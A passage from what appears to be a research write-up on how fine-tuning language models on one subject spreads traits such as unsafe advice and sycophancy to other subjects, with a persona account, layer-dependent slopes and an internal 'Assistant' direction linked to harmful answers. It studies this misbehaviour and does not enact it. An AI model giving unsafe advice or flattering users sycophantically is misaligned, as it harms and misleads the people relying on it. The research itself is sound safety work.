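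where *p*<sub>trained</sub> and *p*<sub>other</sub> are the shares of answers showing the trait on the trained subject and on another subject. Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For each pair of subjects, models from different families fell close to the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved them along it. This regularity suits the persona account, because models trained on similar text may have learned similar links between traits.

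However, when the researchers updated only three layers, the slope β for unsafe advice spreading from medicine to home repairs depended on which layers they chose. It was 0.63 for the three closest to the input and 0.37 for the three closest to the output. Sycophancy spread about equally in both cases. The training examples were the same and carried the same evidence about the Assistant's character, so the persona account alone doesn't explain the difference for unsafe advice. It could if a model represents character mainly in certain layers.

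Researchers could also look for a change of character inside the model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. Models gave more harmful answers when prompts had moved them further from the Assistant, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. If harmless fine-tuning weakened refusal without moving a model along this direction, a change of character would be a less likely cause. Movement away from the Assistant would be harder to interpret on its own, because a model playing an angel is about as far from the Assistant as one playing a demon.
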